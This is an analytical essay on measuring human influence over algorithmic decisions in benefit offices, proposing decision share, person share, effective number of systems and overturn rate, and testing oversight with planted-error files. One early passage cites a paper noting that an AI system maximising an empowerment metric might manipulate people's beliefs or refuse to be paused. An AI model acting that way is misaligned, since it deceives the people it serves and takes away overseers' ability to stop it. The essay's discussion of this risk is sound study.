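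Committees don't make most of the decisions in registers and logs. A typical benefit claim involves one official and one score. If the official may depart from the score, she is on paper a decisive coalition of one, even if she never has. Only what she does when she disagrees with the score can show whether her authority is real. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles, which is closer to what an agency could record.

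Other researchers have tried to measure power by what people can achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops such a metric and considers AI systems that would try to increase it. Some of the resulting incentives look desirable, but such a system might also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused. According to the LessWrong post, formal measures like this can mislead. For example, someone given a remote control to the universe without an explanation of its buttons has many options but little power.

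### Five changes and what the counts detect

We can test the ordinary counts on an imagined region with 400,000 residents and ten benefit offices. In a year, officials rule on 200,000 claims, each from a different person. A score helps them decide half of the claims. Each office has its own model, which scores 10,000 claims, and officials change the proposed result in 8% of the scored claims.

Now consider five separate changes, each starting from that position:

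1. One vendor's model replaces the ten models.
2. The register's editor splits one office's entry in two.
3. Software scores each of the 100,000 claimants ten times instead of once, but an official still rules once.
4. The region starts to issue 300,000 automatic fines a year to 100,000 residents whom no algorithm had affected before, while the benefit offices carry on unchanged.
5. Officials go on signing every ruling but never change a result.

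| Change | Register entries | Models | Algorithmic decisions | Decision share | Affected people | Effective number of systems | Human influence changed? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Starting position | 10 | 10 | 100,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 10 | – |
| One vendor | 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Split entry | 11 | 10 | 100,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 10 | No |
| Ten scores each | 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 91% | 100,000 | 10 | No |
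| Automatic fines | 11 | 11 | 400,000 | 80% | 200,000 | 1.8 | Partly |
| Signatures only | 10 | 10 | 100,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 10 | Yes |

The move to one vendor changes who has influence. Ten offices used to choose and adjust their own models, but now one company's choices shape all 100,000 scored claims. Officials can still change the result of a case as easily as before. The counts of decisions and people stay the same, and so does the number of register entries, because each office still has one.

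The number of models falls from ten to one, but it would have fallen just as far if the offices had hardly used nine of the ten. Only a measure of concentration, such as the effective number of systems, distinguishes the two situations.

Splitting an entry changes nothing outside the register, which is another reason to calculate the effective number from models. If it were calculated from register entries, the split would raise it from 10 to about 10.5 and make the region seem slightly less concentrated.

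If every score counts as a decision, scoring each person ten times instead of once raises the algorithm's share of decisions from 50% to 91%. Officials still rule on the same claims, so their influence is unchanged if the extra scores don't determine any outcomes. But if any of the ten scores could stop a payment without an official's approval, officials would have lost influence, and those scores should count as decisions.

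The region's fines add algorithmic decisions without replacing any human ones, and 100,000 more people are now subject to such decisions. Officials keep their influence over claims, but human influence over the fines is limited to writing the rules, because no official reviews individual fines. The effective number falls to 1.8 because fines now make up three-quarters of all algorithmic decisions, not because of concentration among the benefit offices.

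When officials stop changing results, the numbers in the table stay the same, because the offices still use the same software, decide the same claims and affect the same people. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would also stay the same if an analyst calculated them from the official rules, because those rules still give every official the authority to disagree.

### Four figures to publish together

Each figure in a usable indicator has to cover something the others miss, which suggests publishing the decision share for each type of decision, the person share, the effective number of systems, and the overturn rate. The overturn rate is the number of algorithmic results that people changed divided by the number of cases in which a person ruled after seeing the algorithm's result.

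With repeat scores recorded as checks and fines reported separately, the region's indicator for benefit claims would look like this:

| Change | Decision share for claims | Residents affected by any algorithm | Effective number for claims | Overturn rate for claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting position | 50% | 25% | 10 | 8% |
| One vendor | 50% | 25% | 1 | 8% |
| Split entry | 50% | 25% | 10 | 8% |
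| Ten scores each | 50% | 25% | 10 | 8% |
| Automatic fines | 50% | 50% | 10 | 8% |
| Signatures only | 50% | 25% | 10 | 0% |

The split entry and the repeated scores no longer cause false alarms, while each of the other changes moves one figure. The fines would also get their own line, with a decision share of 100%. Their overturn rate would be blank, because no official decides them. A zero would wrongly suggest that officials had looked at the fines and agreed with them.

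The wrong denominator can make the overturn rate misleading. If the region divided the 8,000 changed results by all 1,000,000 scores, the rate would appear to fall from 8% to 0.8% when the software started scoring each person ten times. A newspaper could then report that officials had nearly stopped disagreeing with the software, although they had changed as many results as before.

An office can calculate the overturn rate only if it saves the algorithm's proposed result before the official makes a decision. If the decision overwrites the proposal, no one can tell afterwards whether the official agreed with it. The office should also record how long the official spent on each case. Without the figure showing that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, the denials would have looked like the doctors' own decisions.

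The four figures could be merged into one score, but only with caution. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues argue for a composite index of how power is shifting between groups such as AI companies, governments and the public. They want to draw attention beyond AI's capability and adoption, and they argue that indices such as the Human Development Index have influenced policy because they are easy to read. But they also list measuring power by a single number as a common mistake, and they propose that experts and other stakeholders agree on the index's design.

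The separate figures are a safer guide to human influence over decisions than a composite score. Suppose ten offices move to one vendor in the same year that their officials start to check scores more carefully. The composite score might stay level, and a reader would not learn that a flaw could now reach every office or that officials had become more likely to catch it.

Even together, the four figures miss some losses of human influence. They would not change if software removed options before officials saw a case, as with the appeals panel. They also don't measure whether an office could manage without its software. Moon and Boudreaux recommend assessing this separately, by checking whether an organisation still has the expertise and institutional knowledge to restore human decision-making. An office could test this by deciding a few hundred claims without the software each year and recording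 how long they took and how many rulings were later overturned on appeal.

### When the algorithm is usually right

A low overturn rate may simply mean that the algorithm is usually right. If 1% of its results are wrong, a perfect official would change only 1% of them. Publishing the rate could encourage managers to demand more changes, and officials could comply by changing correct results.

A short formula shows how far the objection goes. Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that officials correct, and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Then:

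overturn rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Three invented offices could have these figures:

| Office | Results that are wrong (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct results changed (*f*) | Overturn rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| South | 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| East | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

North has the lowest overturn rate and the best oversight. South and East both overturn one result in twenty, but South's officials catch a quarter of the errors, while East's do no better than if they chose which results to change at random. Ranking offices by overturn rate would therefore be a mistake.

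The objection is right about rankings, but it doesn't make the rate useless. North's officials keep their influence because they would change a wrong result, and an office can test whether they would. The LessWrong post suggests sending overseers examples that they should flag and checking whether they do. An office could measure *c* directly, without putting real claimants at risk, by mixing invented files with known errors into the normal workload. It could measure *f* with invented files that have correct scores.

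The test doesn't need many files to expose an official who signs without checking. Someone who catches half of all errors has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20 planted errors. Someone who catches 14% would miss all 20 about one time in twenty. Missing all 20 is therefore strong evidence that the official catches few such errors, but it doesn't prove that she catches none.

A commenter on the post thinks the test would catch many failures of oversight but warns that it concentrates on errors that are easy to anticipate. It also leaves out institutional reasons for failure. An official may notice an error and say nothing for fear of liability, or report it to an office that takes months to respond. The planted files should therefore go through the whole process, and an error should count as caught only if someone corrected the result in time.

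Planted errors work less well when there is no agreed right answer. Two careful officials may disagree about whether a family's circumstances justify an exception, and an office can't plant an error in such a case. Accuracy can't explain a low overturn rate there either, because neither answer is the accurate one. The farming trial dealt with this by randomising the agent's preference, but a benefit office could hardly let chance influence a real claim.

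An office could instead ask officials to record their own ruling on each case in a random sample before they see the score. If their initial rulings differ from the score in 15% of cases but their final rulings differ in only 3%, the score must have changed the ruling in at least 12% of the sample. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

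Recording a view first may not protect people from being swayed. In the farming trial, participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. But the record still lets the office measure the influence by showing which rulings changed. Independent reviewers who don't know which ruling came first can then judge whether the score led officials to correct mistakes or abandon sound judgements.
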